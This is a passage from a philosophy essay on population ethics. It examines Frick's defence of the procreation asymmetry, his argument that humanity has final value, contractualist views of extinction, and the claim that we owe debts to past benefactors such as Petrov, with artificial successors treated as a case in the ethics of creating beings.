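Moving from A to C takes a unit from the third person and adds a happy person. If adding a happy person is neutral, one would expect the third person's loss to make C worse than A, but neutrality implies that C isn't worse. The argument uses a third outcome, B = (3, 2, 5, 1), which only adds someone to A and so isn't worse than A. C is better than B, because the same four people have 13 units between them instead of 11, and have them more equally. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which neutrality rules out. So C isn't worse than A. Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because a supposedly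 neutral addition can stop a loss from making the outcome worse.

Frick replies that the principle behind this complaint can't be right. Broome's principle is that a change that is bad overall for the existing people should still be bad when combined with a neutral addition, and a change that is good for them should still be good. Now consider

D = (3, 4, 4, 2)

In D, the second person gains 2 units compared with A and the third loses 1, so the original three gain 1 unit overall. The fourth person's arrival is neutral. D is therefore better than A on Broome's principle. The same principle makes C worse than A, so D must be better than C. But C and D each contain one life at 2, one at 3 and two at 4. They differ only in who gets which life, so an impartial ranking should treat them as equally good.

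This is an effective reply, but it doesn't show that neutrality is true. The contradiction arises only if adding a person at 2 and adding a person at 4 are both neutral. If only lives at 3 are neutral, the newcomer in C is worth 1, which makes up for the third person's loss, and the newcomer in D is worth −1, which cancels the others' gain. A, C and D are then equally good, and Broome's principle doesn't conflict with impartiality. So Broome can treat the example as one more reason to give up neutrality across a range of lives, while Frick can treat it as a reason to give up the principle. Anyone who sides with Frick still has to accept that C is no worse than A, though they can add that the third person has a complaint about it.

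### Whether the account explains the asymmetry

Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, argues that promising is a poor comparison. Suppose you are going to bring your friend cookies anyway. Making and keeping a promise to bring them adds nothing good, whereas making and breaking it would be bad. Total utilitarians can therefore agree that there is no reason to make the promise. But creating a happy person does add something good for someone. Justice is also a poor comparison, on at least some views of justice. John Rawls's principles of justice apply to people who cooperate with one another, and someone living alone on an island has no reason of justice to join others. On this view, even people who already exist have no reason to enter relationships merely so that those relationships will be just.

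Aaron also tests the principle behind the Selection Requirement on one of Frick's comparisons. Frick thought that if you could hire either of two people at the same cost to yourself, you should choose the one who would keep more of the money after tax, even if the total good done were the same. Aaron imagines two freelance designers. One would keep $4,000 and buy a computer for $2,000. The other would keep $5,000 but pay $3,000 for the same computer because of an import tax. Both are adequately paid, and each ends up with a computer and $2,000. When Aaron describes the case to people, they tend to say it doesn't matter whom you hire.

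He is right that these comparisons give total utilitarians no reason to change their minds. The comparisons may still help someone who already accepts the asymmetry, by showing that there are other cases where the prospect of failing is a reason not to do something, but the prospect of succeeding is no reason to do it.

A more serious criticism is that Frick has built the asymmetry into his starting point. In a discussion of Frick's article, Chappell points out that a reason to make it true that (if I create a person, her life is worth living) is logically equivalent to a reason to avoid creating someone whose life isn't worth living. Aaron constructs a mirror image of it, a reason to make it false that (if I create a person, I don't make her happy). The only way to make this false is to create a happy person. Someone who accepted both reasons would be back to thinking there is reason to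 create happy people as well as reason not to create miserable ones.

Frick could object that Aaron's mirror image isn't a conditional reason, but just a reason to create happy people that Aaron has written in a complicated way. That seems true, but by Chappell's equivalence one could also say that Frick's reason is just a reason not to create miserable people, written in a complicated way. So the conditional form doesn't explain the difference. Bykvist and Campbell reach a similar conclusion in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025). They find the two rules of inference plausible and Frick's account better than earlier ones, but they argue that his account needs a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect reaffirms the original one.

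(There is also a gap in the rules themselves. Aaron notes that they apply only when it is unalterable that the child will be miserable. Suppose a couple could raise a child well, but everyone who knows them can foresee that they will neglect it terribly. Rule 2 gives them no reason not to conceive, because a good life for the child is within their power. Frick could extend the rule to what people can foresee, but he would have to be careful about doing the same to Rule 1. He limits that rule to what people can't avoid so that someone with an evil aim, who could give it up, doesn't thereby get a reason to pursue it efficiently.)

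Frick acknowledges that his standards are asymmetrical and that relying on them alone would beg the question. He thinks the argument about people who never exist supplies the independent support, so his case depends on that argument, and Chappell thinks it fails. Someone who never exists can't lack happiness in any way that should concern us, but she can't enjoy freedom from misery either. If we ask only what is true of her in the world without her, we find nothing to regret or be glad about. To get a reason against creating a miserable child, Frick has to consider the world in which she exists and suffers. But if we consider the world in which a happy child exists, we find someone flourishing. Chappell sees no principled ground for counting the suffering against one world but not counting the flourishing in favour of the other.

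The natural explanation of the procreation asymmetry is that morality is about avoiding complaints. A miserable child will have a complaint about what we did, whereas a happy child we never create won't exist to complain. Many philosophers like this explanation, but Thornley shows in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* how hard it is to develop. Suppose you can leave Amy with a life worth 1 unit, or raise her to 49 and create Bobby at 49, or create only Bobby, at 100. A recent theory by Joe Horton has the implication, which is very hard to believe, that you may leave Amy at 1 but may not choose the option with both at 49, because Bobby could then complain that he might have had 100. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue in *The parent trap* that theories on which an act's rightness depends on whether one performs it do no better. Such theories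 can require people to create happy children, even when this makes them worse off, merely because some other option would have been wrong.

The critics are right that Frick hasn't given people who reject the asymmetry a reason to accept it. He has shown that someone can consistently accept it and say that the woman should have Y instead of X. That is more than the other theories in the table achieve, but it leaves readers a choice between two starting points, and Pummer's button is a good test of which one they prefer.

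### Are people all downside?

Chappell also has a moral objection. Keeping a promise is at best neutral, since you have only avoided breaking it. If people are like promises in this respect, a human life can at best be not bad, and a planet of flourishing people would be no better in terms of welfare than a barren rock. Chappell considers this view of humanity's value appallingly nihilistic, and thinks that respecting people includes wanting them to have good lives, not just to avoid bad ones.

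Chappell's criticism is partly unfair. Frick thinks that once someone exists, or is going to, there is always some reason to make her life better, however good it already is. He wants people to have good lives and denies only that their good lives are a reason for them to exist. Many parents similarly love their two children without feeling regret on behalf of a third they never had. But Chappell is right that if someone could create either a planet of happy people or nothing at all, Frick's account of welfare gives them no reason to choose the people. Frick's reason is instead that humanity has final value.

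If only the bad things in a life counted when deciding whether to create it, it might also seem wrong to have any children, since every life contains some pain. As Aaron explains, Frick answers that the good things in a life can weaken the reasons against creating it without being reasons in favour. Similarly, having antivenom in the fridge weakens the case against keeping a cobra but isn't a reason to keep one. This seems coherent, but it is a little odd that 20 units of happiness in a life can fully make up for 20 units of suffering, while the next 50 units of happiness count for nothing in favour of creating it.

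### What follows for humanity and its successors

Frick's account is about parents choosing whether to have a child. The discussion below extends it to humanity's end and to successors, which Frick does not do.

In the invented figures for violent replacement, the gain from happier successors outweighed the loss to the people killed. On Frick's view, the successors' happiness is no reason to create them. Only the loss to the people killed remains, so the replacement is clearly bad on welfare grounds, without any appeal to a constraint against killing. This is an advantage over the welfare aggregation view.

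But by the same reasoning, the happiness of the next 100 billion humans is no reason to create them either, so Frick's view provides no welfare-based objection in the last generation case. Aaron argues more generally that if the asymmetry is true, our reasons to avoid extinction may be significantly weaker.

Future people's welfare may even count against continuing humanity. If humanity continues, some future people will almost certainly have miserable lives. Each of those lives is a reason against continuing, and on the strict asymmetry the happy lives are not reasons in favor. Frick's antivenom reply doesn't obviously help, because it is about the good and bad parts of a single life, not about one person's happiness making up for another's misery. If successors could be designed never to be miserable, creating them would avoid this problem, while having children would not.

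Frick mentions a weaker version of the asymmetry, on which a person's future happiness gives some reason to create them only if their welfare would be above a certain level. He says his defence could be adapted to it. On the weaker version, if human lives mostly fell below that level and successors' lives above it, there would be a welfare reason to create successors but none to have children.

The Selection Requirement creates a further difficulty in the peaceful replacement case. Suppose that either human children with 50 units each or artificial successors with 60 will follow the people now alive. This looks like the woman's choice between X and Y. Nobody has to be created, but if somebody will be, there is a reason to create the ones whose lives will go better. So a view that gives no reason to create successors when the alternative is creating no one still seems to give a reason to prefer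 them to our own children.

Several things limit this reason. It applies only if we have to choose, so it doesn't count against having children on a planet with room for both. Frick states the requirement for a choice between one possible person and another, so it doesn't settle what to do if there would be many more humans than successors. The requirement also assumes that all else is equal, and it won't be if humanity has final value. Frick allows that the reason to have Y instead of X may be weaker than the reason not to make an existing person worse off, since having X wrongs nobody.

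Chappell asks how, under the Selection Requirement, we should compare beings whose best possible lives are not equally good, a question that bears directly on successors. He imagines a child with a severe congenital condition whose life would be good, and the best she could have. If a life fully meets its standard by being as good as it can be for that individual, we should create her rather than another child who would be far happier but fall slightly short of her own potential. Worse, we might have to prefer worms living the best possible lives for worms to people at 99% of their potential.

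To apply this to successors, suppose that human lives can reach at most 80 units and successors' lives can reach 1,000. Human children with 50 units would have 62.5% of their maximum, while successors with 60 units would have only 6% of theirs. By this measure, the Selection Requirement would favour the humans.

Frick can't use this solution, because he rejects the relative measure. He says we have reason to want a new person's life to go as well as possible "in an absolute sense". If a congenital condition keeps someone's life mediocre, we should regret this for her sake, even if her life could never have gone better. He also says the standard has no upper limit. This standard gives the right answer about Chappell's child and the worms, but it puts the successors ahead by 60 to 50.

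It also has a strange consequence for ordinary people. Chappell sees no reason to regret, for a happy chicken's sake, that its life lacks the richness of a human life. Similarly, if successors could have lives worth 1,000, it would be odd to feel sorry for a thoroughly happy ninety-year-old woman because her life was worth only 80.

Chappell suggests that Frick might do best to limit the Selection Requirement to cases where the same scale naturally applies. Two human children would share a scale even if one had a congenital condition, but a human child and an artificial mind might not, in which case the requirement would give no reason to prefer either. Frick's principle does require the two standards to be of the same kind, but he describes that kind simply as the standard of someone's well-being, which artificial successors with welfare would presumably share. To limit the requirement as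 Chappell suggests, he would need to explain why the difference between a human and a machine matters when the difference between a healthy child and a severely ill one doesn't.

Even the limited version would not prevent gradual change. Parents who can alter their children a little are choosing between two very similar possible people, or between two ways the same child could turn out, and the same scale surely applies to both outcomes. If the alteration would make the child's life go better, Frick's principles give the parents a reason to make it. Their children and grandchildren will have the same reason when they become parents, and so on until the descendants are no longer human.

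## Frick on the final value of humanity

By denying that people's future happiness is a reason to create them, Frick gives up the best-known explanation of why humanity should continue. He still thinks it should, and he admits that if the procreation asymmetry left us with no reason to care when humanity ends, this might be enough to refute it. So he needs a second argument. (Beard and Kaczmarek would say that he gave up on the first one too easily.)

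Frick doesn't think Scheffler's reasons are enough to explain why we should try to prevent extinction. Some of our efforts to prevent it, such as looking out for large asteroids, concern disasters that would probably happen many centuries or even millennia from now. If those efforts make sense, the reason can't mainly be our own survival, or our need for a few more generations to carry on our projects.

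James Lenman also rejects the Argument from Additional Lives, but he concludes that nothing can replace it. In *On becoming extinct* (2002), he argues that since humanity will end anyway and some generation has to be the last, it makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint whether the end comes sooner or later. As Handfield explains in *A good exit*, Lenman compares our dismay at the thought of imminent extinction to the feelings of people who have planned on having children and find that they can't. Their disappointment is reasonable, but it concerns their own lives and hopes.

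One might answer that humanity would be dying young. Kavka, Bennett and Michael Tooley, who has also written on the ethics of creating people, each defended a version of this idea. Lenman replies that the history of a species, unlike a human life, has no natural shape. Today is humanity's childhood if people are still around in a million years, and its old age if they disappear tomorrow. Frick agrees. He says that humanity isn't "a super-individual" and that it loses nothing by coming to an end, because it can't enjoy life and its only projects are those of its members. He therefore can't say, as Nebel perhaps could, that extinction would be bad for humanity, and needs a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's being worse off.

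### The argument

Frick calls his answer the Argument from the Final Value of Humanity. In paraphrase it goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. If a thing has final value and can last when people take care of it, then responding properly to its value includes being disposed to help it survive.
3. Humanity can last if people take care of it.
4. So each generation collectively has a pro tanto moral reason to help humanity survive.

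Frick assumes the first premise without arguing for it. He lists some capacities that make humanity special: complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, making and appreciating art and music, scientific knowledge, and a sense of history. He points out that people commonly attribute final value to natural wonders, great works of art, species, languages and cultures, and says it seems extremely plausible that humanity has it too. For a detailed defence, he refers readers to the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston. He concludes only that if we agree that humanity has final value, we have a reason to protect it.

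Frick does more to support the second premise. People spend millions every year on saving rare plants and animals, including some with no known scientific or aesthetic value. Others work to save dying languages because they think these languages are valuable in their own right and so deserve to survive. They needn't believe that anyone is better off for speaking the language, and the speakers' children might earn more if they grew up speaking English. Frick also appeals to Cohen's contrast between valuing and cherishing, and to Scheffler's link between valuing and preserving.

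There are exceptions, such as childhood in Cholbi's example. Frick himself makes an exception for experiences and events, after the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed it out to him. Someone can value a concert and still let it finish. He suggests that we should savour such things and cherish things that can last.

The conclusion is about what a generation has reason to do collectively, so Frick can also accept the procreation asymmetry. A village may have good reason to keep its volunteer fire brigade going, but no particular villager has to join as long as enough others do. Similarly, while billions of people are alive and many of them want children, humanity's final value gives no particular couple a reason to have a child. If births had nearly stopped and only twenty couples could still have children, those couples would have a moral reason to consider it, though not necessarily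 a strong one. The 2017 version of the argument leaves open exactly what they would have reason to do. Frick thinks this reason would be outweighed or disappear if conditions became so bleak that future lives wouldn't be worth living.

### White rhinos and jazz

Lenman had raised two objections to the idea that humanity's special traits make it valuable. First, suppose that white rhinos have final value, and that we could have either 20,000 of them in each of the next ten generations or the same total all at once, with 200,000 in the next generation and none afterwards. If the value of white rhinos is a reason to want more generations of them, it seems to be an equally good reason to want more of them at one time. But Lenman doesn't think it matters much how many white rhinos there are at any one time, so he doesn't see why it should matter how many generations there are.

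His other objection is that, although jazz is wonderful, hardly anyone regrets that there was none in the sixteenth century. If a time without jazz is no worse for lacking it, then presumably a future without jazz, or without people, would be no worse either.

Frick replies that both objections assume that the only proper response to a valuable thing is to promote it, or bring about as much of it as possible. Promoting is the right response to some values, but others call for respecting, protecting or cherishing the things that have them. For example, someone who values friendship looks after her friends. If she neglected them to arrange more friendships between strangers, we would think she had misunderstood what is valuable about friendship. Frick's own example is Aboriginal culture in Australia. Anyone who values it has reason to want it to have members in the future, but needn't think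 the world would be better if the culture had as many members as possible. When a form of life or a species has final value, he says, we should care about "the ongoing instantiation of the universal", meaning that instances of it should continue to exist.

Frick answers the objection about jazz with the word "ongoing." A jazz fan can want the clubs in her city to stay open without being sorry that there weren't any in 1550, because there was nothing there to keep open. Frick adds that people can similarly be terrified of dying within five years and not mind that they weren't born five years earlier. This comparison is less helpful than the jazz example, since people presumably fear death because they have something to lose, and Frick has just denied that humanity does. But he needs it only to show that people can coherently feel differently about the past and the future.

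Handfield's case against valuing a species' longevity fails for a similar reason. He imagines two complete histories of humanity. In one, a population the size of New York City's lasts for a fairly short time. In the other, a population the size of the English town of Swindon's lasts for much longer. Each life in one history has a counterpart in the other that is neither better nor worse. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history and concludes that it isn't intrinsically good for a species to last. Frick can agree that there is no reason to prefer either, because someone comparing them from outside isn't looking after anything. People living in the final century of the shorter history would be in a different position, because they could either keep humanity going or let it end.

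The drawback of this reply to Lenman is that if final value gives us reason only to preserve humanity, it gives us no reason to create it. Someone choosing between Chappell's planet of flourishing people and a barren rock would have nothing yet to preserve, so humanity's final value would give them no reason to choose the people. Most people who share Chappell's reaction will therefore think that Frick's two arguments together still leave something out.

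### Making new people

Like Cohen's view, Frick's would give people a reason to have children for humanity's sake, but it isn't obvious that an attitude of cherishing could do this. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, asks what Frick wants us to cherish. If it is human beings, by his own account we can respect their value without wanting more of them, but humanity will die out if nobody has children. She reports that Frick has told her he doesn't intend this conclusion. If it is humanity, the remark about not wanting more instances doesn't apply, since there is only one humanity.

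Frick compares two things people want to preserve, the Great Sphinx of Giza and a forest, and thinks humanity is like the forest. The Sphinx can last for a very long time without anyone building another one. A forest can't last unless new trees grow, since every tree in it will eventually die. People who value a forest therefore have to want more trees, though they needn't want more forests.

The comparison with a forest supports Frick if humanity as a whole has final value. New people are then needed for humanity's sake, as new trees are for the forest's, and only in the numbers that keep humanity going. Finneron-Burns asks how many trees it takes to make a forest. The minimum number of people is also vague, but that is a problem only when the population is close to it.

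The more serious difficulty is that this makes the argument depend more heavily on the first premise. Most of the capacities on Frick's list, such as reasoning, responding to moral considerations and enjoying music, belong to individuals. They are an excellent reason to think that each person matters, but the argument requires that humanity as a whole is valuable in its own right. That doesn't follow from the value of each person, just as it doesn't follow that a queue matters because everyone in it does.

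Frick's best answer is probably that some of the things he lists exist only between people. Nobody could have developed a language, a science or a musical tradition alone, and a sense of history requires earlier generations. He evidently thinks such connections matter, because he says that much of humanity's value would be lost if people hatched from eggs and each generation vanished before the next one hatched. On this view humanity, like an orchestra, can do things that none of its members can do alone. This seems a promising way to support the first premise, but it would need an argument that Frick doesn't give.

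### What conservation shows

Frick can hold that numbers don't matter in themselves and still easily explain why conservationists want larger populations, since these are safer from extinction. According to Callender's *On the Horns of a Dilemma*, the southern white rhino came close to dying out about a century ago and has since recovered to around 20,000 animals. Conservationists were delighted by the increase and would surely have been disappointed with a stable population of fifty, but fifty rhinos could all die in one bad year. The test of Frick's view is whether anyone thinks that, once the rhinos were perfectly safe, there would be a further reason to have 40,000 of them instead of 20,000. It isn't clear that many people do.

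Conservation also shows that it is not unusual to create new members of a kind for the sake of the kind, since keepers breed endangered animals for this purpose. Still, people treat these animals in ways they wouldn't treat each other, and nobody would run a breeding programme for humans.

It is less clear that conservation shows that species have final value. People spend money on saving species, which is evidence that they value them, but they may have other motives. Environmental philosophers still debate whether the untimely extinction of species is bad, and *The ethics of species extinctions*, by Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, reviews the possible grounds for thinking that it is. So Frick is supporting his disputed claim that humanity has final value by comparing it with another disputed claim.

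Rarity may be part of the explanation. *Rarity and Endangerment* describes a woman, Maria, who sees a rhino at the zoo and thinks it wonderful. When the keeper tells her that it is a Javan rhino, one of the last of its kind, she thinks it precious as well. If much of our concern for endangered species is like Maria's, it may not extend to a species with 8 billion members, although humanity is rare in another sense, because as far as anyone knows no other species has produced a symphony. Guilt may also matter. Callender says that rhinos are in danger mainly because of poaching, so saving them partly means stopping people from doing wrong. That motive is missing if people peacefully stop having children.

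Languages are a better comparison in this respect, since a language can die out because its speakers choose to raise their children in another one. Many people find this sad and think the parents have some reason to pass the language on, though few would say they act wrongly if they don't. But the children will exist whichever language they learn. Breeding rhinos shows that people will create new members to save a species, and reviving a language shows that a group can have reason to carry on something it would rather drop. Keeping humanity going when nobody wants children would involve both, but neither comparison does.

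### Whether a human being can judge

Frick is human, and the capacities he lists as valuable are ones that humans are good at. One might suspect that his list reflects only loyalty to his own species.

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that such loyalty is nothing to be ashamed of. He thinks the idea of importance from the point of view of the universe is left over from a religious picture of the world. In his view, human beings are important to us, but they are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, because it has no point of view. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, the fact that they are human is reason enough to send help, and we don't first check how intelligent they are.

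Williams doesn't think appeals to language and culture improve on this reason. Someone might defend using insecticide by saying it is simply better for creatures with science and literature to flourish than for insects to. Williams replies that if the test is impressiveness, nothing in evolution is more spectacular than the variety of insects. If the claim is instead that culture matters more in absolute terms, it again relies on the point of view of the universe.

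Frick's first premise is only that humanity has final value, and he is happy to say the same about other species. He doesn't say that humans matter more than insects, so Williams's point isn't quite a direct attack on the premise. It becomes a problem if Frick also wants to explain why the end of humanity would be far worse than the end of a species of beetle, as nearly everyone believes. He would then have to say that language, art and science give humanity more value than beetles have, and Williams would ask from whose point of view that is true.

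Frick could answer that humanity's extinction would be a loss from our point of view. Final value needn't be intrinsic, so humanity's could depend partly on its relation to us. Final value also doesn't require anyone to be around afterwards to notice the loss. Williams quotes with approval Nietzsche's story of clever creatures on a distant planet who invented knowledge and then died, after which it was as though nothing had happened. But people can judge now that a future without humans would lack something worth keeping, just as someone can care what happens to her garden after her death, even if nobody will ever see it.

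Reasons of this kind, however, may apply only to those who share the point of view. Drawing on Williams, Finneron-Burns says that it wouldn't matter from the standpoint of the cosmos whether humans or robots had the capacities we prize, but it may matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This reason is close to Scheffler's reasons of love. Frick presumably wants more, since he offers a moral reason that people have whether or not they feel kinship, so he has to say that humanity is worth cherishing and not only that humans cherish it.

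Williams tests loyalty to humanity by imagining benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted aliens who know our history well. They conclude that things will never go better in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Humans who accept only arguments that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

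Several critics think Williams defends favouring humans too easily. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that humans also judge from a human point of view when they decide that humans are *not* more important. So people who reject human privilege needn't be claiming to speak for the universe. The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much favouring our species resembles racism and sexism, and that he ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Christopher Grau discusses these objections in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams. Williams answers the comparison with racism by saying that racists who had to justify themselves relied on falsehoods about other people's abilities, whereas "they're human" works as a reason without any such support. That is a real difference, but favouring humans could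 still be a prejudice even if it needs no further justification.

Loyalty and final value are different reasons, and this difference matters more for Frick's purposes. A loyal human would side with humanity even if the aliens were right about everything. If humanity has final value that anyone could recognise, the aliens should also count its loss as bad, although they might think the loss justified. That Frick or his readers find the first premise plausible isn't much evidence for such value, because loyal humans would probably find it plausible whether or not it was true.

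We can reduce the bias by considering a case where we aren't on either side, such as a distant civilization with its own languages, music and science, which humans will never meet or hear from. Its last members are dying peacefully, and nobody will follow them. If that seems a pity, and not only because there will be fewer happy lives, then our respect for these capacities isn't just loyalty to humanity. Many people would probably react this way, which gives Frick's first premise some of the support it lacks. But the same reaction implies that anyone with these capacities could belong to something with final value, including humanity's successors. If so, the only reason to favour humanity over successors who don't exist yet is that humanity is already here to be preserved.

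## Duties owed to persons and debts to the past

If humanity has final value, as Frick thinks, people have a reason to keep it going, but they don't owe this to anyone. Many ordinary duties are owed to a particular person. If you promise to water your neighbour's tomatoes while she is away, you owe it to her. She can let you off, and if you forget, she has a complaint against you. But if a thousand-year-old yew stands on your land, where nobody else will ever see it, you probably have a reason not to chop it up for firewood, though you don't owe this to anyone and nobody could let you off.

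Some philosophers think an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. Parfit called this the No Complainants Claim. If the claim is true, it is hard to see how taking Glover's drug could be wrong, since everyone takes it willingly and nobody else will ever exist.

### Scanlon's contractualism

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known theory of this kind. He thinks an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. Suppose you promised to water your neighbour's plants. She could reasonably reject a principle that let people break promises whenever they felt like it, because she would never be able to rely on anyone's word, whereas keeping your promise takes you only a few minutes.

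Beard and Kaczmarek identify two restrictions that Scanlon places on the grounds for rejecting a principle. One, the individualist restriction, is that only individuals' objections count, and these can't be added together. In Scanlon's example, a man called Jones is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station and is getting painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. The lost enjoyment of millions of viewers might add up to more than Jones's pain, but no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his, so we must rescue him.

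Under the impersonalist restriction, impersonal values are not themselves grounds for rejecting a principle. Someone who would miss walking under a yew tree could object to a principle that allowed people to cut it down, but she couldn't object merely because the tree is valuable.

Together, the restrictions exclude both the final value of humanity and the total welfare that extinction would prevent, so only the objections of individual people remain.

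### Finneron-Burns on extinction

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, applies contractualism to four things that might make extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- Rational life and civilization would be lost.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- There would be various psychological traumas.

She concludes that only the last two count. The loss of civilization is an impersonal loss unless it makes somebody's life worse, and then it presumably belongs with the psychological harms.

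Finneron-Burns argues that we don't wrong people by not creating them. On her account, we wrong someone by failing to take her interests into account, which means ignoring a burden that our principle would place on her. If a principle allows us not to create someone and we don't, she never exists, so she bears no burden. Finneron-Burns adds that existence isn't one of a person's interests, because people have to exist before they can have any.

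Finneron-Burns thinks an act can be wrong without harming anyone. A drunk driver may get home without hitting anybody, but pedestrians could still reject a principle that allowed drunk driving. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, she deals with such cases by considering "standpoints", or positions that people might occupy. Crossing the road is one such position, but not existing isn't, because nobody could ever occupy it.

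If she is right, violent replacement is wrong because it kills people. The last generation and peaceful replacement cases depend on how the people who are left would feel. If people would lose heart in an infertile world, as Scheffler predicts, they would have a serious complaint against anyone who caused the infertility. They would have a much weaker complaint against neighbours who didn't want children, since a principle requiring people to become parents would impose a heavier burden. The people who take Glover's drug have no complaint, because they are contented.

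This also affects how contractualists should think about disasters. Suppose a war killed 8 billion of 16 billion people. Each victim would have the same complaint as each victim of a war that killed everyone in a population of 8 billion. After the second war there would be no future generations, but that adds nothing to the wrong except the distress of people who know it before they die.

### Whether people who never exist can have claims

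Beard and Kaczmarek try to show that contractualists can give weight to people who might never exist. One way would be to treat never existing as equivalent to having a life with zero welfare, so that anyone we could have given a good life is worse off without it. They see a serious problem with this, because nearly everything people do affects who later exists, if only by changing when couples meet or conceive. Every principle would then leave countless possible people with a strong complaint, and perhaps no principle would be acceptable.

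Beard and Kaczmarek prefer a distinction that Parfit explored in his last paper. A good life can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing, since never existing would have no value for her, not even zero. When we decide whether to create her, we choose between an outcome that is good for her and one that isn't. They argue that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens, so we can fail to take account of her interests by not creating her. She has this interest in the outcome where she exists and is glad to be alive.

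They compare this with creating someone whose life would be miserable. Finneron-Burns would probably agree that creating such a person wrongs her, even though the harm comes from being created. If someone can have a complaint about being created when her life is bad, why can't she have a claim to be created when her life would be good?

One answer is that there will be someone to whom we must justify our conduct if we create the miserable person, but not if we decline to create the happy one. Finneron-Burns can reasonably rely on this difference, because it matters in a theory about justifying our conduct to each person. But people have to assess principles before acting on them, when it may not yet be settled who will exist. It isn't obvious that a person's reasons can count at that stage only if she turns out to exist.

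Finneron-Burns also worries that the claims of possible people would outweigh everyone else's, because a whole life is such a large benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that contractualists can treat a claim to exist as a different kind of claim and give it lower priority. A government could then spend money on treating sick children instead of paying healthy couples to have more children, even if each additional child would gain far more than each sick child.

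They don't think their arguments would force Finneron-Burns to change her mind. They accept that a contractualist can legitimately hold that possible people have no claims, but they deny that contractualism requires this view.

### Debts to the past

Kaczmarek and Beard also argue that letting humanity end would wrong people in the past who made sacrifices for its future. This argument doesn't require unborn people to have any claims. They first published it in 2020, and their paper *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* defends it against Finneron-Burns.

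Kaczmarek and Beard's main thought experiment is about a man called Jeff, who desperately needs a liver transplant. A stranger called Michael gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He has been foolish, but he also seems to have wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard generalize from this case to what they call the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose someone makes a great personal sacrifice that duty does not require, and reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good. Those others wrong her if they then fail to promote that good.

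Stanislav Petrov, one of their real examples of people who helped to prevent a nuclear war, was the Soviet officer on duty one night in 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. He judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one, at considerable risk to himself. If humanity now willingly took Glover's drug, his decision would have given it little more than another century, when it might have given it many thousands of years. On the Unfinished Business Account, this would wrong him, at least if he acted partly for the sake of that longer future.

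A debt to past people such as Petrov would give contractualists someone with a complaint about humanity's end. Petrov died in 2017, but most people think the dead can be wronged, for instance when someone breaks a promise made to them at their deathbed.

Kaczmarek and Beard limit what a debt to the past can require. It cannot require a greater sacrifice than the original one, and it should broadly fit our own long-term interests and our idea of a good life. Petrov risked his career. Raising a child you don't want could easily be a greater sacrifice, so what he did can hardly oblige you to become a parent.

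### Whether the debt is real

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous. One could say that Petrov's act has already been well worth what he risked, so humanity could end now without wasting it. But if we have to realise every possible benefit, it is hard to see when humanity could ever end without wasting it.

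Kaczmarek and Beard answer that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, so they don't need a point at which it has achieved enough. The strength of our obligation depends on how much difference we would make to the sacrifice's worth, what we would have to give up, and how well the obligation fits burdens we are already disposed to bear. This is a good answer because many moral reasons come in degrees, and a reason to do more can be weak without disappearing.

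Kaczmarek and Beard described the wrong as a betrayal of trust. Finneron-Burns objects that trust requires an agreement, which we can't have with people who died before we existed. In her example, you give your neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will set up a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen. She denies that they have betrayed your trust. Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours have betrayed it but were adequately justified, because giving up the kitchen would have been a sacrifice. In their view, a benefactor trusts people to respond to moral reasons, including those her sacrifice creates, rather than to carry out her wishes.

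Perhaps they don't need the word "trust", but the absence of an agreement still matters. Jeff could have refused the liver, and by accepting it he arguably took on some responsibility for looking after it, whereas nobody born after 1983 could have refused what Petrov did.

Finneron-Burns's other main criticism is that the argument assumes existing can benefit people. Someone must receive the benefits that would make past sacrifices worthwhile. If the recipient is humanity, she thinks the benefit can only be a longer lifespan. If the recipients are future people, the benefit is their existence, and many of the philosophers Kaczmarek and Beard want to persuade don't think we have any moral reason to provide that.

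Kaczmarek and Beard favour the second option. They say they assume only that a good life is good for the person who lives it, not that this is itself a moral reason to create her. The moral reason comes from the past person whose sacrifice would otherwise be worth less. They also point out that many people alive today would never have existed if there had been a nuclear war. These people aren't better off than if they had never existed, but it seems appropriate for them to be grateful to Petrov. (They could also be grateful to him for saving their parents.)

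The argument is consistent, but its conclusion is hard to accept in ordinary cases. Suppose that Jeff stays sober, lives happily to ninety, and has no children because he doesn't want any, though he could have had three with good lives. Michael's sacrifice would have achieved more if Jeff had had them, so Kaczmarek and Beard seem committed to saying that Jeff wrongs Michael a little, even if Jeff's own preferences justify it. Most people wouldn't think Jeff owed Michael even an explanation, because he hasn't wasted anything. The people who take Glover's drug are more like this Jeff than the one who drank himself to death.

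Finneron-Burns therefore has the stronger case in the main dispute, although Kaczmarek and Beard answer some of her objections well. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, also finds her critique convincing.

Even if the debt were real, it would give us little reason to prevent humanity's replacement. Petrov presumably wanted human beings to survive, but on Kaczmarek and Beard's account his wishes don't settle what we owe him. If good lives make his sacrifice worthwhile, billions of flourishing successors would make it worthwhile too. Kaczmarek and Beard cite Frick to show that humanity's good needn't consist only in lasting longer, and they could say instead that the good Petrov made possible is the survival of something with final value. But then the debt to him would depend on Frick's first premise.

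### Reasons owed to nobody

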